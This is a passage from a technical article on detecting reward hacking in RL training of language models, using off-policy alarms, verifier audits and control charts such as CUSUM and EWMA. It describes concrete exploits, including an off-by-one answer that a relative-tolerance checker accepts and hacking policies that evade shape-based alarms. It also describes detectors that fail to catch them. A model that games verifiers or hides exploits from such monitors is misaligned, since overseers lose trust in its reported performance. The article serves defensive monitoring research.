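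The researcher therefore built the hackers by imitation, training the model on thousands of moves from a scripted player that picked the guesses with the highest expected tile reward. For one hacker, the scripted player collected tiles for about four and a half turns and then tried to solve the game. This hacker solved 64.5 percent of games, up from 53.0 percent for the starting model, which would look like an improvement on its own, but it took more turns and its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

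The log held 2,000 games by a well-behaved reference policy that chose a random word 15 percent of the time. To estimate another policy's reward from these games, the researcher gave each game a weight $w$, the probability of its guesses under the other policy divided by their probability under the logging policy. The *effective sample size* is the share of the $n$ games that still count after weighting:

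$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{n\sum_j w_j^2}$$

A value below 0.05 triggered the alarm because it meant the log no longer covered the new policy's behaviour well enough. All three hackers that the researcher tested this way scored 0.00. They often chose words that the reference policy almost never picked, and the probability ratios multiply over a game. If each turn halves the effective sample size, six turns reduce it to 0.016 of its starting value.

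The best benign policy also triggered the alarm. It had another round of training on a scripted solver's games, and its true score was roughly twice the reference policy's. It played so differently from the logged behaviour that its effective sample size was only 0.03. A damaged policy that was worse on both scores had an effective sample size of 0.12 and did not trigger the alarm. The alarm measured distance from the logged behaviour, which both hacking and real improvement can greatly increase.

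To control for distance, the researcher adjusted the temperature of a benign policy until its weights varied about as much as one hacker's. Four of six diagnostics still tended to single out the hacker. None met the predefined criterion, which required a diagnostic to track the gap between flawed and true reward more closely than it tracked distance.

The groups separated better on the share of a policy's guesses that the reference policy would have made almost only through random exploration. This share was at most 0.05 for benign policies and 0.15 or 0.16 for the hackers. However, the researcher had withdrawn a fourth hacker after two repeats showed no real drop in its true score, and that policy had a share of 0.12, the same as the damaged policy. This share may partly reflect the scripted player's unusual vocabulary. All the hackers also came from the same flawed reward, and the log analysis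 used one random seed.

The log would stop covering a math policy even sooner. If each token raises the average squared weight by 1 percent, the effective sample size for a 500-token solution is about 0.007. A live training run has fresh rollouts, so it does not need to reweight old ones. But an alarm on KL divergence from the starting model has the same problem, because a policy that has become much better at math has also moved far from that model.

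### Exploits that leave the shape unchanged

The off-by-one error mentioned earlier comes from a September 2026 audit. Esther Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four rule checkers on answers that were correct or incorrect by construction. One checker first compares the strings, then allows a small numerical error, and finally tries symbolic algebra. For an answer $a$ and a reference $g$, the numerical step accepts any answer with

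$$\frac{|a-g|}{|g|} \le 10^{-4}$$

The checker accepts an answer that is off by one when $g$ is at least 10,000. It accepted all 206 such answers and none of the 1,081 off-by-one answers to smaller references. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer. The audit included no training runs, so it does not show how easily a policy would learn to exploit the error.

A policy could exploit the checker this way on counting problems. There are 20,001 whole numbers from 10,000 to 30,000 inclusive. A policy that subtracts the ends and forgets to add one gets 20,000, which the checker accepts. For the range from 10 to 30, the same mistake gives 20 instead of 21, and the checker rejects it. If the training set has many large ranges, the faulty rule could persist. The responses would look the same as usual, except that the working might be a few tokens shorter.

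The tolerance also allows rounding, and the permitted error grows with the size of the answer. The value of $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576, and the checker accepts anything within 104 of it, including 1,048,600, so the policy has no incentive to get the last two digits right. Accuracy plateaued for the same reason with the relative-error trigger of Egashira and colleagues, which had a much wider tolerance.

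No threshold on shape can catch these errors if exploit and honest responses have the same shape. Let $S$ be the full set of shape statistics for a response and $T$ the values that trigger an alarm. For any choice of $T$,

$$\Pr(S \in T \mid \text{exploit}) - \Pr(S \in T \mid \text{honest}) \le d$$

where $d$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions of $S$, which is zero when they are identical. In that case, an alarm that catches 30 percent of exploits also flags 30 percent of honest responses. A stricter threshold lowers both rates equally, and adding more shape statistics does not help. Comparing accepted with rejected responses does not help either, because replacing some correct answers with slightly wrong ones leaves the shape of the accepted side unchanged.

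Comparing the shape of accepted and rejected answers can also flag a harmless verifier fault. Esther Xin found that Math-Verify's default LaTeX setting rejects a correct fraction if a full stop follows it. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93 percent of that setting's failures on forms it is supposed to handle. If a policy sometimes adds the full stop, accepted and rejected answers will differ clearly in punctuation even though both are correct.

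Copied hints can also leave response length and format unchanged, as in the digit-replacement task of Moya and colleagues. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) proposes a test for such shortcuts, called TRACE. It cuts off the model's reasoning at several points, makes the model answer immediately and measures how often that answer passes. A copied answer passes even when most of the reasoning is missing. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the TRACE score rose sharply once the policy began to exploit a loophole but did not rise in runs without hacking.

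TRACE requires extra generation and would probably miss the counting error, because the policy still has to do most of the calculation to reach 20,000. Checking the content of the answer is more direct and needs little computation. The verifier already has the reference, so the training code can log which verifier step accepted each answer and how far it was from the reference. A growing share of whole-number answers that pass only through the numerical tolerance would reveal both the counting error and the rounding. This check still depends on the reference being correct.

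## Setting alarm thresholds

An alarm on a noisy statistic will sometimes go off in a healthy run. A higher threshold makes this rarer but delays the alarm in a run that has gone wrong. Factory engineers handle the same trade-off with *control charts*, which compare each new measurement with the range that a process produces when nothing is wrong. A training run is harder to chart than a production line because a healthy policy keeps changing.

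### Choosing a baseline

A chart needs a baseline, a stretch of steps that shows the statistic's normal level and spread. The first few dozen steps are a poor choice because the policy is still learning the format. In the Qwen2.5 runs described earlier, repeated boxes disappeared within 15 steps and reward levelled off before step 30, so steps 30 to 80 would be a reasonable baseline for a similar run. Until step 80, a team can use fixed limits based on samples from the starting model, such as a cap on the number of accepted answers under 30 tokens.

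An exploit may already be spreading during the baseline window. In the arithmetic runs of Egashira and colleagues, the relative-error exploit had pushed the false positive rate close to 1 by about step 50, so a baseline taken from steps 30 to 80 would have included the exploit as normal behavior. Before adopting a baseline window, the team should therefore have a trusted checker rescore a sample of the accepted responses from it.

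Short baselines also cause false alarms. A standard deviation estimated from 50 steps has a standard error of about 10 percent. If the estimate is 10 percent too low, a limit meant to be at three standard deviations is at 2.7, and a healthy run crosses it every 144 steps on average instead of every 370. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, recommends widening the limits to allow for this error. In its example with 100 baseline measurements, raising one chart's limit multiplier from 2.94 to 3.38 gives 90 percent confidence that false alarms will be no more frequent than planned.

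### Removing the trend

Let $x_t$ be the statistic at step $t$. The simplest correction for drift fits a straight line $a + bt$ to the baseline and converts each later value into

$$z_t = \frac{x_t - (a + bt)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the baseline values around the line. In a healthy run, $z_t$ should average zero and have a standard deviation of 1.

The line becomes less reliable as the run moves away from the baseline. With 50 baseline steps, the standard error of the slope is about $\sigma/102$ per step, so the line may be off by two standard deviations 200 steps from the middle of the baseline. Subtracting the average of the last 20 steps avoids this problem but removes part of the signal. The subtraction hides about 43 percent of an exploit's effect if the effect grows by 10 percent per step, and 90 percent if it grows by 1 percent per step. A compromise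 is to refit the line about every 50 steps, using only steps where a trusted checker found no exploits in a sample of the accepted responses.

A metric's spread can drift too. *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture course (Bourazas, 2026), gives the example of a chart that should produce one false alarm every 200 steps. If the standard deviation doubles and the mean stays the same, the chart goes off after about 15 steps. Response lengths usually vary more as they grow, so charting the logarithm of length is safer.

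The standard error of the within-problem difference between accepted and rejected responses depends on how many groups contain both kinds. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), Esther Xin sampled eight responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B to each of 24,998 math problems, and about two thirds of the groups received the same reward for all eight. At that rate, a batch of 128 problems would leave about 43 usable groups. The standard error of the length difference in the earlier example would then be about 40 tokens instead of 26, and a change of 87 tokens would be only slightly more than two standard errors. The chart should therefore recompute the standard error at every step.

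Changing the data, the token limit or the verifier invalidates the old baseline. To get a new one without waiting 50 steps, a team can pause updates and sample several batches from the current policy under the new settings. If only the verifier changed, the team can rescore stored responses instead, because their text has not changed.

### Three kinds of chart

The simplest chart raises an alarm when $|z_t| > 3$. It tests each step separately, so it misses small changes that persist.

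An *exponentially weighted moving average* (EWMA) gives recent steps the most weight:

$$E_t = \lambda z_t + (1-\lambda)E_{t-1}, \qquad |E_t| > L\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}\left[1-(1-\lambda)^{2t}\right]}$$

The average starts at $E_0 = 0$, and the alarm goes off when the inequality on the right holds. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and $L = 2.938$, the limit settles at 0.98, so an average shift of one standard deviation is enough to cross it.

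A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) adds up the evidence since the statistic last looked normal:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

The running sum $S_t = \max(0, S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$ starts at $S_0 = 0$ and triggers an alarm when it exceeds $h$, where $z_t$ is the metric's deviation from its baseline in standard deviations. Subtracting $k$ pulls the sum down in a healthy run, and taking the maximum with zero discards old evidence that nothing was wrong. A second sum uses $-z_t$ to detect a fall in the metric. The best value of $k$ is half the shift that the team wants to detect, so $k = 0.5$ suits a shift of one standard deviation.

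Suppose $z_t$ takes the values 0.2, 1.1, 0.9, 1.8, 1.4, 2.1 and 1.6. None reaches 3, so the fixed limit does not trigger an alarm. With $k = 0.5$, the cumulative sum is 0, 0.6, 1.0, 2.3, 3.2, 4.8 and 5.9. It passes $h = 4$ at the sixth step and $h = 5$ at the seventh.

The usual measure of a chart is its *average run length*, the mean number of steps before it raises an alarm. It should be large when there is no shift and small after one. The figures below are for charts that detect both upward and downward shifts. Those for $h = 4$ come from an approximation in Bourazas's course, and the rest from the textbook chapter.

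| Shift in standard deviations | Fixed limit of 3 | EWMA, $\lambda = 0.2$ | CUSUM, $h = 5$ | CUSUM, $h = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 | About 169 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 40 | 38 | About 27 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 | About 8 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 | About 3 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 | About 2 |

On average, the CUSUM with $h = 5$ detects a shift of one standard deviation four times as fast as the fixed limit and raises fewer false alarms. The fixed limit is slightly faster for very large shifts, so engineers often run both charts together. A false alarm can come much sooner than the average, and the fixed limit has a 24 percent chance of one in the first 100 steps.

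The approximation, which Bourazas credits to the statistician David Siegmund, also shows what a higher threshold costs. For a CUSUM that watches one direction,

$$\text{average run length} \approx \frac{e^{2k(h+1.166)} - 2k(h+1.166) - 1}{2k^2}$$

with no shift. To get the delay after a shift of $\delta$, replace $k$ with $k - \delta$. With $k = 0.5$, raising $h$ from 5 to 7.35 lengthens the average time between false alarms from about 940 to 10,000 steps. The delay after a shift of one standard deviation rises only from 10 to 15 steps. The time between false alarms grows exponentially with $h$, while the delay grows roughly in a straight line.

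An exploit grows gradually, so these tables do not describe it exactly. In the earlier example, ten-token exploits replaced ordinary 600-token responses, and the log-odds of an exploit rose by 0.1 per step. Ignoring noise, the fixed limit on mean length goes off when exploits make up 4.8 percent of the batch. A CUSUM with $h = 5$ goes off at about 2.4 percent, seven steps earlier. Noise would make both alarms go off earlier on average and reduce the gap between them. *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024), the manual for a free R package, describes functions that compute average run lengths when the mean drifts, so a team can test its settings against a gradual change.

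### False alarms from ten statistics

If nothing is wrong and $z_t$ follows a normal distribution, it falls outside three standard deviations 0.27 percent of the time. A team that checks ten independent statistics for 1,000 steps makes 10,000 comparisons and can expect about 27 false alarms, or one every 37 steps. To average one false alarm over the whole run, the team would have to set each limit at 3.89 standard deviations.

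The expected number of false alarms would still be 27 if the statistics depended on one another, but the alarms would cluster. For example, the number of boxes and the number of distinct boxed values usually rise together, so one unusual batch can set off both alarms. Ten two-sided CUSUM charts would give about 21 false alarms in 1,000 steps with $h = 5$ and about 59 with $h = 4$. One-sided charts that detect only shifts in the suspicious direction would give half as many.

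### Correlated rollouts and correlated steps

Eight responses to one problem carry less information than eight responses to different problems. If $\rho$ is the correlation within a group of size $G$, then $n$ rollouts are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (G-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Esther Xin measured the correlation of rule-based verifiers' errors within groups and found a value of 0.53, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.56. Eight rollouts then count as 1.70, and a batch of 1,024 counts as about 217.

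Suppose 1 percent of responses normally have some unusual feature. With 1,024 independent rollouts, the upper three-sigma limit is

$$0.01 + 3\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{1024}} = 0.019$$

or 1.9 percent. With 217 it is 3.0 percent. A team that ignored the correlation would set its limit far too low and get many false alarms.

The correlation of 0.53 is only illustrative here, because it describes verifier errors, not the response features a run would chart. It also varied widely with the form of the answer. It was about zero for answers with units, 0.09 for those with trailing spaces and 0.69 for those with square roots. In the same example, a correlation of 0.09 gives a limit of 2.2 percent and 0.69 gives 3.2 percent. Esther Xin warns that part of the correlation may come from problem difficulty, because hard problems produce more errors in every response. That matters less for an alarm,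 which has to allow for the extra variation whatever its cause.

If a chart's $\sigma$ comes from the variation between baseline batches, it already includes the effect of this correlation. The correction is needed when the limit comes from a formula or from the spread of individual responses within one batch.

Correlation between steps needs a separate correction. The policy changes slowly, so batches with long responses tend to follow one another. Bourazas considers a CUSUM chart designed to give a false alarm every 200 steps on average. If each step's deviation carries over half of the previous one, the chart gives a false alarm every 38 steps instead. Charts should use raw values rather than smoothed dashboard curves, because smoothing adds more correlation. Neighbouring values in a five-step moving average have a correlation of 0.8 even when the raw data have none.

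The standard remedy is to predict each value from the previous one and chart only the prediction error. This restores the intended false alarm rate but makes the chart less sensitive, because the prediction follows part of the real change. With the same carry-over of one half, a lasting shift of one standard deviation looks like a shift of only 0.58, and a CUSUM with $h = 5$ takes about 28 steps to detect it instead of 10.

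### Rare events

Three-sigma limits assume a roughly normal distribution, which is wrong for events that happen less than a few times per batch. Suppose a baseline of 50 batches contains no accepted answers under 30 tokens. The estimated mean and standard deviation are then both zero, so the limit is zero and a single such answer would exceed it. But the true rate could be as high as 3/50, or 0.06 per batch, the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval.

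The Poisson distribution gives suitable limits for rare and independent events. The next table compares these limits with the three-sigma rule, which would give 1.35 false alarms per 1,000 steps in one direction if the counts were normally distributed.

| Expected events per batch | Three-sigma alarm | False alarms per 1,000 steps | Alarm for at most 0.1 false alarms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
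| 0.06 | 1 event | 58 | 3 events |
| 1 | 5 events | 3.7 | 7 events |
| 5 | 12 events | 5.5 | 16 events |

Three short answers are 0.3 percent of a 1,024-rollout batch, so the exact limit still detects the exploit in the earlier example long before mean length does. When ordinary short answers cluster on one easy problem, the count exceeds a Poisson limit too often. Counting the problems with at least one short answer, rather than the answers themselves, reduces these false alarms.

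Counts can also go into a CUSUM. To detect a rise from $\mu_0$ to $\mu_1$ events per batch, the chart adds each count and subtracts

$$k = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\ln \mu_1 - \ln \mu_0}$$

For a rise from one event per batch to three, $k$ is 1.82. A batch with one event lowers the sum by 0.82, and a batch with three raises it by 1.18.

### How researchers have graded detectors

All these run lengths are derived from probability theory. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have measured lead times and false alarm rates for alarms based on response length, truncation, boxed answers, answer tags and entropy with a math verifier.

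Setting a threshold starts with defining onset, because the definition changes how much warning an alarm gives. Deng and colleagues define onset as exploits reaching half the batch, and *Which Loopholes Get Found?* uses a rise of five percentage points. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) counts a model as hacking once exploiting responses outnumber correct ones, or once its accuracy falls below half that of the base model. Suppose an exploit's share of the batch starts near zero, grows by 0.1 in log-odds per step, and sets off an alarm at 2 percent. The alarm comes 39 steps before onset if onset means half the batch. If half of the other responses are correct, exploits outnumber correct answers at one third of the batch, and the lead is 32 steps. With onset at 5 percent, the lead is nine steps.

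The closest published test of detectors uses tasks with no single correct answer. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a test environment called CHERRL. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B to follow instructions (the VerInstruct dataset) or answer health questions (HealthBench). One judging model scored the responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A second judge added 0.5 to the reward whenever a response contained a planted shortcut, such as a favoured phrase or praise for itself. The total reward minus the first judge's score is therefore the amount the policy gains from the shortcut.

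They define onset as the first step at which two smoothed signals pass their thresholds together:

$$t_{\text{onset}} = \min\{t : \tilde{G}(t) \ge g \ \text{ and } \ \tilde{M}(t) \ge m\}$$

$\tilde{G}$ is the average reward gap, and $\tilde{M}$ is the share of high-scoring responses that contain the shortcut. The researchers combined gap thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with share thresholds of 15, 20, 25 and 30 percent, for 12 pairs. The reference onset is the most common onset step across the pairs, and the earliest and latest steps give an interval around it. Six of eight runs developed an exploit.

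The table also shows the predictions of two detectors. RHDA is an agent that searches the training log with analysis tools. The other is a simpler monitor that reads three responses, with their reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. Neither was given the reward gap or told which shortcut to look for.

| Run and shortcut | Reference onset | Interval | RHDA | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
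| HealthBench, friendly tone | 68 | 68–79 | 75 | Missed |
| HealthBench, favoured phrase | 91 | 91–95 | 86 | Missed |
| VerInstruct, favoured words | 116 | 115–161 | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 454 | Missed |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 482 | 332 |

Changing the threshold moved onset by 4 steps in one run and by 142 in another, where the rigid format spread slowly. A claim that an alarm came 50 steps before onset would mean little in the second run, because the choice of threshold alone can move onset by more than that. The reference rule also needs a detector for the known shortcut, and its smoothing uses two future steps, so a live monitor could apply it only after a delay.

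RHDA's errors total 120 steps over the six runs, an average of 20 per run. General-purpose coding agents given the same logs had total errors of 198 to 420 steps. Some of their largest errors came from changes in length and layout. One agent reported length inflation at step 158 of the HealthBench self-praise run, 302 steps before the reference onset. Another flagged heavier formatting 180 steps too early in the three-part format run. In a live run, these would have been false alarms, or at best warnings about something else.

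These results give little indication of how any of the detectors would perform as an alarm. The detectors ran after the event with the whole log available, so RHDA could compare late responses with early ones before deciding when the change began. The false alarm rate is unknown because all six test runs contained an exploit. The evaluation did not include the two runs without an exploit, which would have been a natural test.

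When exploits begin also matters for choosing a baseline. Shortcuts that tended to appear in good responses emerged by step 116, while self-praise, which was more common in poor ones, took more than 450 steps to emerge. The friendly-tone exploit began at step 68, inside the baseline window of steps 30 to 80 suggested above.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) offers a better model for reporting. It compares detectors of false statements in generated text at the same false alarm rate. A trained CUSUM needed 11 to 13 tokens to detect the start of a false passage, compared with 31 for a linear detector that judged each token separately. These delays cover only the passages the detectors caught, so a report also has to give the share they missed. A study of math verifiers could report the false alarm rate, detection delay and missed share in the same way, using clean runs to measure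 false alarms.

### From a tolerated share to a threshold

A team can choose a threshold by working backwards from the damage it will accept. Let $q_{\max}$ be the largest exploit share it tolerates and $R$ the number of training steps that pass before someone can act. If the log-odds of the exploit grow by $r$ per step, the alarm has to go off by the time the share reaches $q_a$, where

$$\ln\frac{q_a}{1-q_a} = \ln\frac{q_{\max}}{1-q_{\max}} - rR$$

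The growth rate is unknown in advance, but earlier experiments give a range. In the HealthBench run with a favoured phrase, the shortcut's frequency rose from 20 to 60 percent in 18 steps, a growth rate of about 0.1 per step. The three-part format took 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent, a rate of about 0.004 per step. The copied hint in the arithmetic experiment had a rate of about 1.8 per step. The next table assumes a tolerated share of 10 percent and a response time of 15 steps.

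| Exploit | Growth per step | Latest useful alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Three-part format | 0.004 | 9.5% of the batch |
| Favoured phrase | 0.1 | 2.4% of the batch |
| Copied hint | 1.8 | None, since the share is far below one rollout per batch |

At a growth rate of 0.1, the CUSUM on mean length with $h = 5$ goes off at 2.4 percent, which is just in time. Raising $h$ to 7.35 makes false alarms about ten times rarer and delays the alarm to about 2.9 percent, which is only two steps later because the exploit's effect is growing. But both percentages assume independent rollouts. A within-group correlation of 0.5 in length roughly doubles the standard error, so even with $h = 5$ the alarm would go off at about 5 percent and leave seven steps to respond. An alarm on the count of very short answers, with a limit of three per batch, leaves about 36 steps.

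An exploit like the copied hint grows too fast for a person to react in time, whatever the threshold. Only an automatic pause would help, and it would need a statistic with very few false alarms. Responding faster to alarms helps most when an exploit grows quickly, while a long baseline and an accurate estimate of the trend matter more for slow exploits.

A threshold may also become less useful over time. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that training can put optimization pressure on any metric used as a stopping signal or a penalty. This pressure is strongest when the metric is part of the reward. A length penalty, for example, teaches the policy to find exploits of acceptable length. The pressure is much weaker when an alarm only informs people, but a team that restarts training after every alarm and keeps the first run that doesn't trigger one will tend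 to select exploits that the alarm cannot detect.

### Responding to an alarm

The first response to an alarm should be the one that takes the least effort and is easiest to undo, because most alarms may be false. The textbook chapter warns against *tampering*, W. Edwards Deming's term for adjusting a process in response to random variation, which makes the process more variable. Lowering the learning rate after every alarm would be an example.

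The training code can automatically save a checkpoint and the full batch of responses at every alarm. It should also keep older checkpoints. A CUSUM estimates that the change began at the step after its sum was last zero, but for a growing exploit this estimate is late. In the length example, the sum starts to rise only when the exploit makes up 0.8 percent of the batch. If the team resumed from that point with the same verifier, the exploit would return to 2.4 percent in about 11 steps.

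Next, a reviewer reads accepted responses from different problems, choosing those that are most unusual on the statistic that set off the alarm. Comparing them with accepted responses from the baseline helps, since the baseline may contain the same habit. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring how common a suspected shortcut is at a few widely spaced checkpoints, finding where it rises, and reading more closely around that point. In one exploratory test, an agent that mainly compared the first and last checkpoints correctly reported an exploit but dated it to step 631 instead of step 116.

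A trusted checker then rescores a random sample of accepted responses to estimate how common the exploit is, since the unusual responses only show what it is. If 5 percent of accepted responses are wrong, a sample of 59 has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one. The team should compare the sample's error rate with the baseline rate, since an imperfect verifier always accepts some wrong answers. If the alarm came from a drop in the amount of working shown, as in the geometry run, the checker has to read the reasoning as well as the answer.

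Moya and colleagues proved a limit on detection, so a more elaborate alarm can't replace this step. They also proved that no automatic correction based only on the training record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct responses.

Training should pause if the rescored sample shows that the exploit has passed the tolerated share, or if it is growing too fast for the review to finish in time. The team can then correct the verifier, rescore the stored responses to confirm that it rejects the exploit, and resume from a checkpoint where the exploit is still rare.

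After the restart, the chart needs a new baseline and should be more sensitive than usual in case the repair has failed. Starting the cumulative sum at $h/2$ instead of zero increases its sensitivity. With $h = 5$, this shortens the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 to 6.4 steps, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430 steps.
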